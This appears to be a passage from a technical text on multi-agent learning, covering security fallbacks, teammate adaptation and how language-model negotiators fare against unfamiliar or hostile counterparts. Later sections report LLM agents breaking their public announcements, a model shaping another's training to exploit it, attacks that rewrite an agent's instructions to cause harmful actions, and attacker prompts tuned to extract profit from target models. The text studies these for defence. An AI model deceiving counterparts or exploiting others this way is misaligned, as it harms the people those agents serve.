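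3. The agent compares the counterpart's action frequencies in the opening rounds with those in recent rounds. If they are close, it treats the counterpart as stationary and plays a best response to the whole history. If they differ but leading has paid well, it continues to lead. Otherwise it plays a best response to recent rounds only.
4. For the rest of the game, the agent regularly checks its average payoff. If the average is more than a small tolerance below the security value, the agent plays its maximin strategy until the next check.

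The fallback in phase 4 stops the expected loss from growing, but it doesn't recover what the agent has already lost. If exploration leaves the agent 100 points behind and it earns only the security value from then on, it stays 100 points behind. Its average shortfall per round falls to 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000, so it eventually meets the safety requirement even though the total loss hasn't shrunk. The loss budgets for zero-sum games in the previous section limit the total more directly.

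Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm on GAMUT, a large collection of games from the research literature. The other players were six learning algorithms and four fixed strategies. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and the researchers compared payoffs in the last 20,000. Their algorithm earned the highest average payoff against every counterpart except itself, and it beat the existing algorithms in nearly all types of game. It always gave way to a player that insisted on leading, so it missed the better outcome in games like Chicken. Because these results come from the end of very long matches, they are weak evidence for how the algorithm would perform in a negotiation of 20 rounds.

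The algorithm also doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best response to any stationary counterpart and two copies that always defect satisfy the compatibility requirement. Powers and colleagues later strengthened that requirement for two players, so that copies have to reach an outcome that neither could improve on without harming the other. They also widened the target class to include counterparts whose moves depend on the last *k* rounds, such as tit-for-tat. This requires a longer exploration period, because the agent may have to see how the counterpart reacts to each possible history of *k* rounds. With two players and two actions each, there are 4 possible histories of one round but 1,024 of five.

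In the later algorithms, copies of the same algorithm recognise one another by playing one fixed action for a set period and then another. Two copies of the version for stationary counterparts averaged 0.496 across games with payoffs between −1 and 1, while two maximin players averaged 0.103.

### Teaching a counterpart

An agent's moves also affect what its counterpart learns. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates this with the following game. The agent chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first in each cell.

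| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the agent one point more than Up, and it guarantees 2. But a counterpart that keeps seeing Down will learn to play Left, which leaves the agent with 2. If the agent keeps playing Up, the counterpart may learn to play Right, which gives the agent 3. Each round of Up gives the agent one point less than its security value of 2 until the counterpart switches, and one point more afterwards. If the counterpart takes 10 rounds to learn, the agent breaks even after 20.

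For two-player games, Powers and colleagues added an opening phase in which the agent uses a version of the Godfather strategy to teach its counterpart. The agent still returns to its security strategy if its average payoff falls below the security value. In their tests, this algorithm earned more than the others in nearly every game, and much of the gain came from games against counterparts outside its target class.

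### No-regret learning

Some learning algorithms reach the security value without a separate fallback. An agent's regret after a number of rounds is what its best single action would have earned against the counterpart's actual moves, minus what the agent earned. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks to zero or below, whatever the counterpart does. One example is Hedge, which shifts probability towards the actions that have done best so far.

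A no-regret agent's long-run average payoff can't stay below its security value. Against any sequence of moves, the security strategy would have earned an expected average of at least that value. This strategy is a mixture of single actions, so at least one of those actions would have earned as much, and the no-regret agent eventually does about as well as the best single action.

For Hedge, there is a standard bound on how long this takes. With *N* actions, payoffs that span a range of *b*, and a match of known length *T*, a suitably tuned version has an expected total regret of at most:

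*b* √(*T* ln *N* / 2)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *N* is 2 and *b* is 5. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is about 93 points, so the agent's expected average is at least 0.907, compared with a security value of 1. Over 100 rounds the bound is about 29 points, so the expected average is at least 0.71. Tit-for-tat's total never falls more than one point below the security value summed over all rounds.

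The larger problem is that regret calculations hold the counterpart's moves fixed. Suppose an agent cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for 100 rounds and earns 300. The counterpart cooperated every time, and defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so the agent's regret is 200. An agent that always defects has no regret, but it earns only 104 because the tit-for-tat player stops cooperating. An agent's regret grows by at least one point each time it cooperates, so a no-regret agent must eventually defect almost all the time. Powers and Shoham give this as a reason not to make low regret the goal when the counterpart adapts. Researchers have proposed stronger notions of regret, which compare the agent with strategies that react to earlier moves.

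### Security and efficiency together

Robert Axelrod's work on the prisoner's dilemma suggested that a successful learner needs two properties, which *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) calls security and efficiency. Security means avoiding exploitation, and efficiency means reaching outcomes that leave little room for mutual improvement when the counterpart is willing to cooperate. Tit-for-tat has both in the prisoner's dilemma. No-regret learners are secure but often inefficient.

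Crandall and Goodrich began with a simple learner that keeps an aspiration level, a weighted average of its past payoffs. If its last payoff met this level, it repeats its action, and otherwise it picks an action at random. Copies of this learner often reach good joint outcomes together, but a clever counterpart can exploit it. In one of their games, action B gives the learner 3 or 2, and action A gives it 4 or −9. The counterpart first lets the learner get 3 from B, which raises its aspiration above 2. It then changes its move so that B gives only 2. Because 2 is below the aspiration level, the learner starts to try A and gets −9. After enough losses the aspiration falls, the learner returns to B, and the counterpart can repeat the cycle. Crandall and Goodrich proved that a modified version of the learner is secure in every such game, at least up to the payoff that its best single action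 guarantees.

Their later algorithm, M-Qubed, learns how its moves affect future payoffs and starts with optimistic estimates, so it tries out cooperation before giving up on it. It also has a loss tolerance *L*. Once the agent's total has fallen *L* below what the security value would have provided, the agent plays maximin permanently. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a security value of *v*, its expected average after *t* rounds is at least:

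*v* − (*L* + *v*)/*t*

If *v* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, the guarantee is about 0.40 after 1,000 rounds and 0.49 after 10,000. In a rock-paper-scissors test against an opponent that knew its probabilities in every round, M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first and took about 3,500 rounds to reach its security value of 0.5.

If the fallback is permanent, an unlucky run of exploratory moves can use up the tolerance and end all cooperation with a counterpart that would have been a good partner. Raising *L* in Crandall and Goodrich's method makes this less likely, but the agent can then lose more to a hostile counterpart.

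### Playing with people

Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms, including M-Qubed and several regret minimisers, across the possible types of two-player game in which each player has two actions. M-Qubed's average payoff ranked 14th in matches of 100 rounds, 20th in matches of 1,000 and fourth in matches of 50,000, so it is a poor choice for short relationships. The regret minimisers did badly, even though regret minimisation is central to the best poker programs. S++ came first at all three lengths. It switches between those of its ready-made strategies that could meet its current aspiration level. These strategies include maximin, several that punish uncooperative behaviour, and a learning algorithm.

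S++ cooperated well with copies of itself but not with people. In four repeated games, a person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, although pairs of people often failed to cooperate too. The researchers then let players send messages from a fixed list before each round, and extended S++ into S#, which could send and respond to these messages. In three studies, 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the last study, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

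S# also rarely abandoned cooperation once both sides had settled into it, and it usually did what it had said it would do. Many human participants broke off successful cooperation, almost always to their own detriment, and a sizable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had behaved like S# in these two ways, pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

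### Counterparts that exploit learning

A counterpart can also take advantage of the way an agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated itself after every 20-round game to earn more. The other, the shaper, updated itself only after five such games, so it learned from how the ordinary learner changed between them. The table gives average payoffs per round after training.

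| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. The shaper trained the learner to keep cooperating while the shaper defected almost every time. The learner's 0.10 is far below the 1 it could have guaranteed by defecting. In matching pennies, the learner lost nearly every round, although tossing a coin would have guaranteed it an expected payoff of 0. Giving one ordinary learner more information about past moves didn't produce these effects.

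In the prisoner's dilemma, a payoff floor would have protected the learner even if it did not know that its counterpart was shaping it. The learner falls behind its security value by 0.90 per round, so a tolerance of 9 points would trigger the fallback after about ten rounds. The floor would not have helped in Chicken, because the learner's payoff of 1.01 is already at its security value. Falling back too readily would also be a mistake, because shaping can benefit the learner. In the stag hunt, the shaper led the learner to a payoff about three times what two ordinary learners averaged.

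Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model in games with two actions per player and no conversation. They showed that a language model can shape another model's training in simple games, but not how easily it could shape a larger model's. A counterpart also has less to shape in an agent that doesn't update itself between deals.

### Announcements that agents don't keep

Agents that can talk may announce their plans, which would make them easy to predict if the announcements were reliable. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they were, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. Afterwards it saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated its trust in each of the others.

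How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups of a single model, Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, GPT's went as high as 96.7%, and Llama's ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. An agent therefore can't assume that a model that is honest in one game will be honest in another. Where the rates were highest, more than 90% of the broken announcements matched a deviation already written in the private plan. The plans are text that the models generated, so they may not reveal what produced the behaviour.

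An agent that breaks its announcement doesn't always hurt the other players. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. Llama agents playing together usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They averaged a payoff of 2.99 each, almost the 3 that players get when everyone orders the cheap meal. GPT agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and got 2 each.

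Llama did badly when it played with other models. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama behaved as though the others' announcements were commitments, and ordered the cheap meal when they said they would order it. The others ordered the expensive one anyway. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. It was wider when Llama announced last.

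Llama could have guaranteed itself at least 2 per round by always ordering the expensive meal, since the worst the others can do is order it too. Among Claude agents, it earned about 0.2 over ten rounds instead of at least 20. If it had switched after one bad round, it would have earned at least 18 from the other nine. Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in most of the other games, where believing an announcement doesn't directly transfer money to whoever made it. A cautious agent can still use a stranger's announcements as evidence, but it should check them against what the stranger then does.

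### When the fallback comes too late

All these fallbacks work only if an agent can recover from a mistake. Powers and colleagues give an example from the prisoner's dilemma in which it can't. The agent faces one of two counterparts, both of which begin by cooperating. One defects forever once the agent has defected, and the other does so once the agent has cooperated. The agent can't tell them apart before it moves, so no strategy does best against both. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that makes the wrong first move gets 2 or 4 points less in every later round, although it can still secure 1. Powers and colleagues therefore judge an agent only on what is achievable after its exploration period. This makes the criterion possible to satisfy, but the agent's owner still bears the loss from a wrong first move.

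A single loss can also exceed all the gains from a relationship. A buyer who pays 80 in advance for a widget worth 90 gains 100 over ten honest sales. Encouraged by this record, the buyer pays 800 for ten more widgets, and the seller disappears, leaving the buyer 700 behind. A rule that checks average payoffs will prevent another payment to this seller, but the buyer needs 70 honest sales from someone else to recover.

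The large order also weakened the threat that had kept the seller honest. Each widget costs the seller 40 to make and earns it a profit of 40. If the seller takes payment for one widget and doesn't deliver, it saves 40, so it has a reason to deliver as long as it expects at least one more order. Not delivering ten widgets saves it 400, so it must expect at least ten more single-widget orders for delivery to be worthwhile.

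When losses may be irreversible, the agent has to check the worst outcome before it acts. Suppose the owner can afford to be at most 80 behind. After the first ten sales the buyer is 100 ahead, so it can pay up to 180 in advance, enough for two widgets but not for ten. This check works only for losses the agent can quantify. If a buying agent tells the seller that the widget is worth 90 to its owner, it can't take the information back, and the seller may charge more in every later deal.

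## Working with unfamiliar teammates

A teammate who shares the agent's payoff has nothing to gain by letting the agent down, unlike a dishonest seller, who gains what the buyer loses. The agent and its teammate can still fail if each misjudges what the other is about to do.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged researchers to build agents capable of ad hoc teamwork, which means cooperating with teammates they have never met, without prior coordination or shared training. In their example, strangers in a park run to help an injured cyclist. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language.

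To compare two agents as ad hoc teammates, an evaluator draws a task and a team that can do it, then removes one member at random. Each agent takes the vacant place in turn, and the evaluator adds up each agent's scores over many draws. The result holds only for the pool of tasks and teammates used.

The usual method resembles carrying a toolbox, as Stone and colleagues put it, with a different tool for each class of teammate:

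1. Before deployment, the developer assembles a set of teammate types and trains a policy that works well with each.
2. During the task, the agent works out which type it has met, for example by the type-based prediction described earlier.
3. It then follows the policy for that type.

PLASTIC-Policy, from 2016, was an early program for working with unfamiliar teammates, according to Rahman, Cui and Stone in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023). Researchers have often tested such agents in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and deliver meals together. The agent in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022) could identify its task in Overcooked without seeing its teammate's actions. It played with only six kinds of teammate, including a greedy cook that never waited for help.

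Sometimes the agent should also teach its teammate. Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus analysed a case in which two teammates take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine and share the winnings. The teacher knows what all three arms pay on average and can pull any of them. The learner can pull only the two worse arms, and it picks the one that has paid more on average so far. Suppose arm 1 pays 10, arm 2 pays 16 or 0 with equal probability, and arm 3 pays 2. The learner's first try at arm 2 paid 0, so it now keeps to arm 3. If the teacher pulls arm 2 instead of arm 1, it gives up 2 on average. But half the time the learner sees a payment of 16 and switches to arm 2, which pays an average of 6 more per pull than arm 3, so the demonstration is worthwhile even if the learner has only one pull left.

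### A game of matching choices

Suppose two teammates each choose A or B at the same time. Each receives 10 if both choose A, 9 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ.

An agent that plays A with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 10*p* if its teammate chooses A and 9(1 − *p*) if its teammate chooses B. The maximin strategy makes these equal, so *p* is 9/19 and the agent guarantees itself an expected payoff of about 4.7. Minimax regret instead equalises the shortfalls from the best response, which are 10(1 − *p*) if the teammate chooses A and 9*p* if it chooses B, so *p* is 10/19.

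| Agent's policy | Teammate chooses A | Teammate chooses B | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Minimax regret | 5.26 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Recognise the teammate and match it | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The maximin agent earns about half of what it could because it prepares for a teammate that tries to avoid matching it, even though such a teammate would also hurt itself. A real teammate that knew the agent's plan would try to match it. But the agent plays A with probability 9/19 and B with probability 10/19, so each action is worth 4.74 to the teammate, and knowing the plan doesn't help it choose. If the agent instead announced A and played it, it would earn 10 with any teammate that listened.

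If the game is repeated, an agent can learn which choice its teammate favors while losing little. Over 20 rounds, it can open with A and then copy its teammate's last choice. This earns 200 with a teammate that always plays A and 171 with one that always plays B, compared with about 95 from maximin play. But if the teammate also copies and opens with B, the two swap choices every round and never match. If each instead tosses a coin after every miss, they have an even chance of matching in the next round and can then keep the choice that matched.

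### Teammates that ruin the task

If we add a third kind of teammate that ruins the task whatever the agent does, every policy in the table has a lowest payoff of 0, including the one that recognises its teammate. Maximin then ranks good policies no higher than standing still.

The agent can still use regret to choose a policy. It couldn't have earned more from the ruinous teammate, so its regret there is 0 under every policy. The largest regrets in the table therefore don't change, and neither does the choice of 10/19 for an agent that can't recognise its teammate.

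This problem affects training as well as the choice of policy. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, point out that a training process that always picks the worst teammate could pick the ruinous one every time, and the agent would learn nothing. Minimizing regret avoids this, but the developer must then estimate the best possible result with every training teammate, which takes a lot of computation. The developer can instead leave out any teammate with whom all policies do equally well, but this keeps teammates with whom the choice of policy barely matters. If the best policy earns 0.1 with some teammate and the worst earns 0, a maximin agent may sacrifice much better results with other teammates to secure the 0.1.

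### Training against the worst mix of teammates

Developers commonly train an agent with a fixed set of partners, each equally likely to appear. Villin and colleagues let the probabilities change during training. The process starts with an equal mix, which also includes copies of the agent itself, and repeats two steps:

1. The agent adjusts its policy to earn more on average under the current mix.
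2. The training program shifts probability towards the partners with whom the agent earns least. In the regret version, it shifts probability towards those with whom the agent has the most regret.

This is Wald's contest with Nature, except that Nature now picks a teammate and the least favourable prior is a mix of partners.

Villin and colleagues first tried the maximin and regret versions in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, with nine simple strategies as partners. They then tested the agents on 512 new strategies that differed slightly from those nine. The maximin agent never averaged less than 3, the amount that constant defection secures, but its largest regret was 9. The regret agent's lowest average was 2.78, and its largest regret was 4.35. The maximin agent had trained mostly with a partner that always defected, so it had hardly learned how to play with one that cooperated.

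They also proved that an agent's worst case gets only slightly worse if every new partner is close enough to some training partner. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the bound is too loose to help. It allows a drop of up to 11.25, more than the 3 the agent had guaranteed, although the measured worst case did not fall at all.

The larger test used a cooking game from Melting Pot, a collection of environments for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks with a limited view of a small kitchen make tomato soup, and both receive a reward of 20 for each delivery. Villin and colleagues created ten training partners with different attitudes to risk and to the other player's rewards, and another ten for testing. They also tested with Melting Pot's own partners. The table shows average results from three training runs in two kitchens.

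| Training partners | New partners: average | New partners: lowest | Melting Pot: average | Melting Pot: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst mix by payoff | 196 | 66 | 274 | 225 |
| Worst mix by regret | 172 | 65 | 207 | 149 |
| Equal mix | 151 | 34 | 172 | 106 |
| Earlier versions of the agent | 152 | 17 | 122 | 41 |
| Copies of the agent | 117 | 7 | 101 | 29 |

Maximin training did best here, despite the argument for regret. Villin and colleagues had assumed that no partner was ruinous, and they suspect that their estimates of the best possible results were too rough for the regret version. Maximin training also beat equal-mix training on the average over the training partners, 267 to 210, even though equal-mix training should maximise that average. This is probably because maximin's changing mix of partners works like a curriculum and speeds up learning, so some of the improvement may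 come from better training rather than caution.

### Choosing teammates for coverage

Training partners cannot prepare an agent for a convention that none of them uses. In the matching game, an agent trained with fifty partners that all choose A learns nothing about B, but two partners are enough if one chooses A and the other chooses B.

Rahman and colleagues generalise this with the minimum coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best response to every possible teammate but would not if any policy were removed. In the matching game, the set is "always A" and "always B", because one of these is a best response to any teammate that chooses independently of the agent. A developer who knew the set could train the agent with one partner for each policy in it.

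Larger games have too many possible teammates to list, so the L-BRDiv algorithm searches for a fixed number of pairs, each made up of a policy for the agent and a partner for it. The algorithm maximises the pairs' returns, on the condition that each policy does better with its own partner than any other policy does with that partner, and each partner does better with its own policy than any other partner does.

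Earlier methods instead penalised partners for working well with policies other than their intended match, so they could miss useful conventions. In one test game, two players walk to the corners of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet at corner A or at corner B, 8 if they meet at C or at D, and 6 if one reaches A or B and the other reaches C or D. A partner that heads for C still earns 6 with an agent that heads for A, and the older methods penalise it for this. Those methods never found all four conventions, but L-BRDiv did. Agents trained with L-BRDiv's partners earned significantly more with unseen teammates in three of the four games that Rahman and colleagues tried, and about the same in the fourth. In a food-gathering game with six possible orders for collecting the items, L-BRDiv found four or five.

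The older penalty can also produce saboteurs. A partner that has to do badly with everyone except its designated teammate may learn to recognise strangers and wreck the task. Rahman and colleagues prevented this in their experiments by hiding information about the other player. They didn't want to rule out saboteurs in general, since a real teammate might behave like one.

### Language models that meet as strangers

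Much earlier work allowed teammates no direct communication, or only a restrictive protocol. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which language models must adapt to one another in ordinary language, with no agreed protocol. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) used a language model with a written rubric to classify Overcooked partners from short records of their behaviour. Retrieving similar examples made the classifications more stable and helped the agent adapt.

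When agents meet only once, there is no behaviour to classify. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination: independently developed agents have to work together the first time they meet. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied it with small games such as Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs 10. Alice has three options:

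- She can end the game, for a payoff of 1.
- She can pay 5 to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal and the pair earns 5 overall.
- She can switch a light on or off as a free signal.

Bob can also decline to guess, for a payoff of 0.5.

If Alice followed a strict security strategy, she would end the game, because Bob might guess wrongly even after seeing the animal. Removing the wall requires only that Bob be competent, while using the light requires a shared convention, because nothing in the game determines whether "on" means cat or dog. If Bob always acts on the signal, using the light is better than removing the wall only when Alice thinks the chance of a shared convention is above 3/4.

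Most of the models that Hayler and colleagues tested signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, which worked with copies of itself but not with other models. In one failed game, GPT-5.2 described the opposite convention as natural. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. GPT-5.2 did so about 75% of the time, but only about 5% when told that its partner was a copy of itself. In that case, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

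Newer models did not solve the problem reliably. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a shared written rule to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. The agents then consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. However, in games where agents had time to establish a convention, they kept choosing the safe option and missed the higher payoff. Hayler and colleagues still prefer this failure to agents confidently using incompatible signals. A developer's choice depends on how damaging a mismatch would be and whether the agents will meet again.

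### Programs for Overcooked and Hanabi

Language models get much better results when they can write and test a program before meeting a stranger. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate with independently written partners. The agents could test their programs only with copies of themselves. The finished programs then played without further help from the language model.

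The table shows average results across six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. The first three rows give results published in 2025 for older methods.

| Method | With its own partner | With a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
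| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Agents trained together through self-play played well with each other but poorly with anyone else. Other-Play discourages conventions that depend on arbitrary symmetries in the game, and Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied population, but neither helped much in these kitchens. The programs written by language models performed almost as well with new partners, and programs by different models also worked together. Some kitchens require players to establish a convention during the game, which the programs did by signalling, watching the response and revising their behaviour.

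Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by language models coordinated badly, but they used older models and allowed only one attempt. Chirra and colleagues let newer models revise their programs, and weaker models still did worse. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program against, which is an improvised form of training for coverage. The models may also benefit from having learned from similar text. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens when asked, and the models' programs also cooperated well in two newly designed kitchens.

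A teammate trained in a separate run of the same method is still fairly familiar, as tests in the cooperative card game Hanabi show. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Human players often agree in advance on what hints mean. Chirra and colleagues paired programs with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a published set of human conventions. The first two rows of the table again show older methods.

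| Program | Own partner | Separate run | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

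The program in the first row cooperates almost perfectly with versions of itself from other runs, yet scores 4.4 with Will-Hanabi. A developer who tested it only with those versions would conclude that it was ready for strangers. Giving Fable a description of the conventions raised its score with Will-Hanabi from 14.9 to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself. The hybrid, a neural network that learns by self-play while also imitating a program written to follow the conventions, did best with both kinds of outside partner. When a written convention exists, telling the agent about it may therefore help more than further training with simulated strangers.

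### When a teammate is faulty or hostile

A team member can also break down or come under an attacker's control. Engineers call this a Byzantine failure when the member may do anything and the others don't know which member it is. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that preparing for every teammate to be hostile is too conservative, since an attacker is unlikely to control them all. Their agents keep a belief about which teammate is hostile, update it by Bayes' rule, and cooperate or defend accordingly.

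Suppose two robots can lift a crate together. The lift earns 10 if the partner is sound and loses 10 if a hostile partner drops it, while moving small boxes alone earns 4. An agent using a security strategy always works alone, so it earns 6 less per task than it could with a sound partner. An agent that acts on its belief lifts the crate whenever it puts the probability of a hostile partner below 0.3. If its initial estimate is 0.1, it lifts the crate and earns the full 10 with a sound partner. If its initial estimate is 0.4, it works alone and may never see the evidence that would lower that estimate.

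Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, acting on updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as acting on the initial belief. Their agents also outperformed earlier methods under several kinds of attack in a food-gathering game and the strategy game StarCraft II. The proof assumes that the agents eventually identify the hostile member, but by then the damage may be irreversible, as it was for the buyer whose seller disappeared with a large prepayment. The method also assumes a single attacker and, as in the experiments, one vulnerable agent at a time.

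A developer who controls the whole team can limit what any one member is able to do. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) automates this for teams of language-model agents. One model proposes a team, including each agent's role, its tools and whom it can talk to. A second model searches for the most harmful way to rewrite one agent's instructions. The first model then revises the design in response to the strongest attacks, and the process repeats. The method selects the team with the best combined score for quality without an attack and safety under attack.

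Safety here means avoiding harmful actions, such as deleting files or sending money to a stranger, rather than guaranteeing a payoff. Judge models score it from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. The starting teams already had two common defences, which limit and filter the tools agents can use. Scores under attack are averages over the five strongest attacks found.

| Task | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, under attack | MaMa team, under attack |
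|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The improved teams often require three separate agents to request, draft and approve a risky action, so a single compromised agent has to deceive the others. In a separate test, the attacker had to cause a specified harmful action. Attacks on the travel-planning team succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 56% when it had only the two common defences. As with KataGo, a better attacker might do more damage than the attackers in these tests.

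Protecting a team against one hostile agent seems to reduce its performance only slightly when no member is hostile. MaMa teams produced work about as good as that of teams designed only for quality, and better work in some tasks. The design process takes a lot of computation because it has to run every candidate team both with and without attacks.

Preparing teams for more hostile agents lowered the quality of their work when there was no attack. Averaged over the four tasks, quality fell from 3.73 in teams designed for one hostile agent to 3.33 for two and 2.85 for three. The personal assistant's quality fell from 3.4 to 1.5, which would make it nearly useless to its owner. Nöther and colleagues conclude that the extra preparation makes teams safer, but average safety was 4.18, 4.25 and 4.05, so the benefit is doubtful unless the teams designed for two or three were also tested against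 more attackers. Most teams designed for one hostile agent stayed safe with up to three, which suggests that a developer should start with that design and test it against more attackers before adding protection.

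## How language-model agents fare against unfamiliar negotiators

A negotiating agent can guarantee itself its reservation value by refusing every deal worse than walking away. Recent models usually refuse such deals when the other side bargains in an ordinary way. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on TERMS-Bench, in which an agent bargains over one price with a simulated buyer or seller. In 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. The simulator never goes beyond its own limit, so any deal in these cases meant the agent had gone beyond its own. Twelve models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

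That test gave each agent its limit as a single number. In a commercial version, the profit on a deal also depended on resale value, delivery costs, overheads and order size. GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed in this version, even though it walked away from 66% of its negotiations.

Before scoring starts, some benchmarks remove models that can't keep to a limit. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation cases from business-school courses, started with 326 models and kept 13. One of the entry tests was whether a model reliably walked away when no deal could benefit both sides. Because of this screening, the benchmark's scores don't measure how often models in general accept losing deals.

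### An opponent that learns what works

Agents keep to their limits much less reliably when the other side has practised against them. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested six models against an attacker whose instructions had been tuned to make money from each of them. The attacker was always GPT-5.2, and only its instructions changed. A search program wrote variants of the instructions, tried each in negotiations, and kept the four that earned the attacker the highest average profit. It repeated this for five rounds. The program used only profit to choose between variants, with no list of known attacks and no judge to rate the messages.

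The attacker and its target played four games of up to ten turns each:

- Ultimatum bargaining: the players divide 100. Each has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 to share.
- Bilateral trade: a buyer values an item at 80, and it costs the seller 40.
- Public project: each player values a project at 70, and it goes ahead if their contributions reach 100. Otherwise both get their money back.
- First-price auction: both players value the item at 30.

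In ultimatum bargaining, a player's surplus is its share of the 100 minus its cost of 30. The two surpluses add up to 40 if the players agree, and both are 0 if they don't. An attacker with a surplus above 40 must have taken more than 70 of the 100, which leaves the target with less than its cost and worse off than if it had refused. The table gives average surpluses over 20 negotiations.

| Target | Attacker before the search | Attacker after the search | Target under attack | Target with added rules |
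|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the attacker took about half of the available 40. Afterwards, it averaged more than 40 against five of the six targets and slightly less than 40 against the sixth, GPT-5.2. The two sides' averages in the GPT-5.2 negotiations add up to 26, which implies that about 13 of the 20 ended in a deal and that GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 in each of those deals. GPT-5.2 refused more often than the other models, but when it agreed to a deal, it lost almost as much as the weakest of them.

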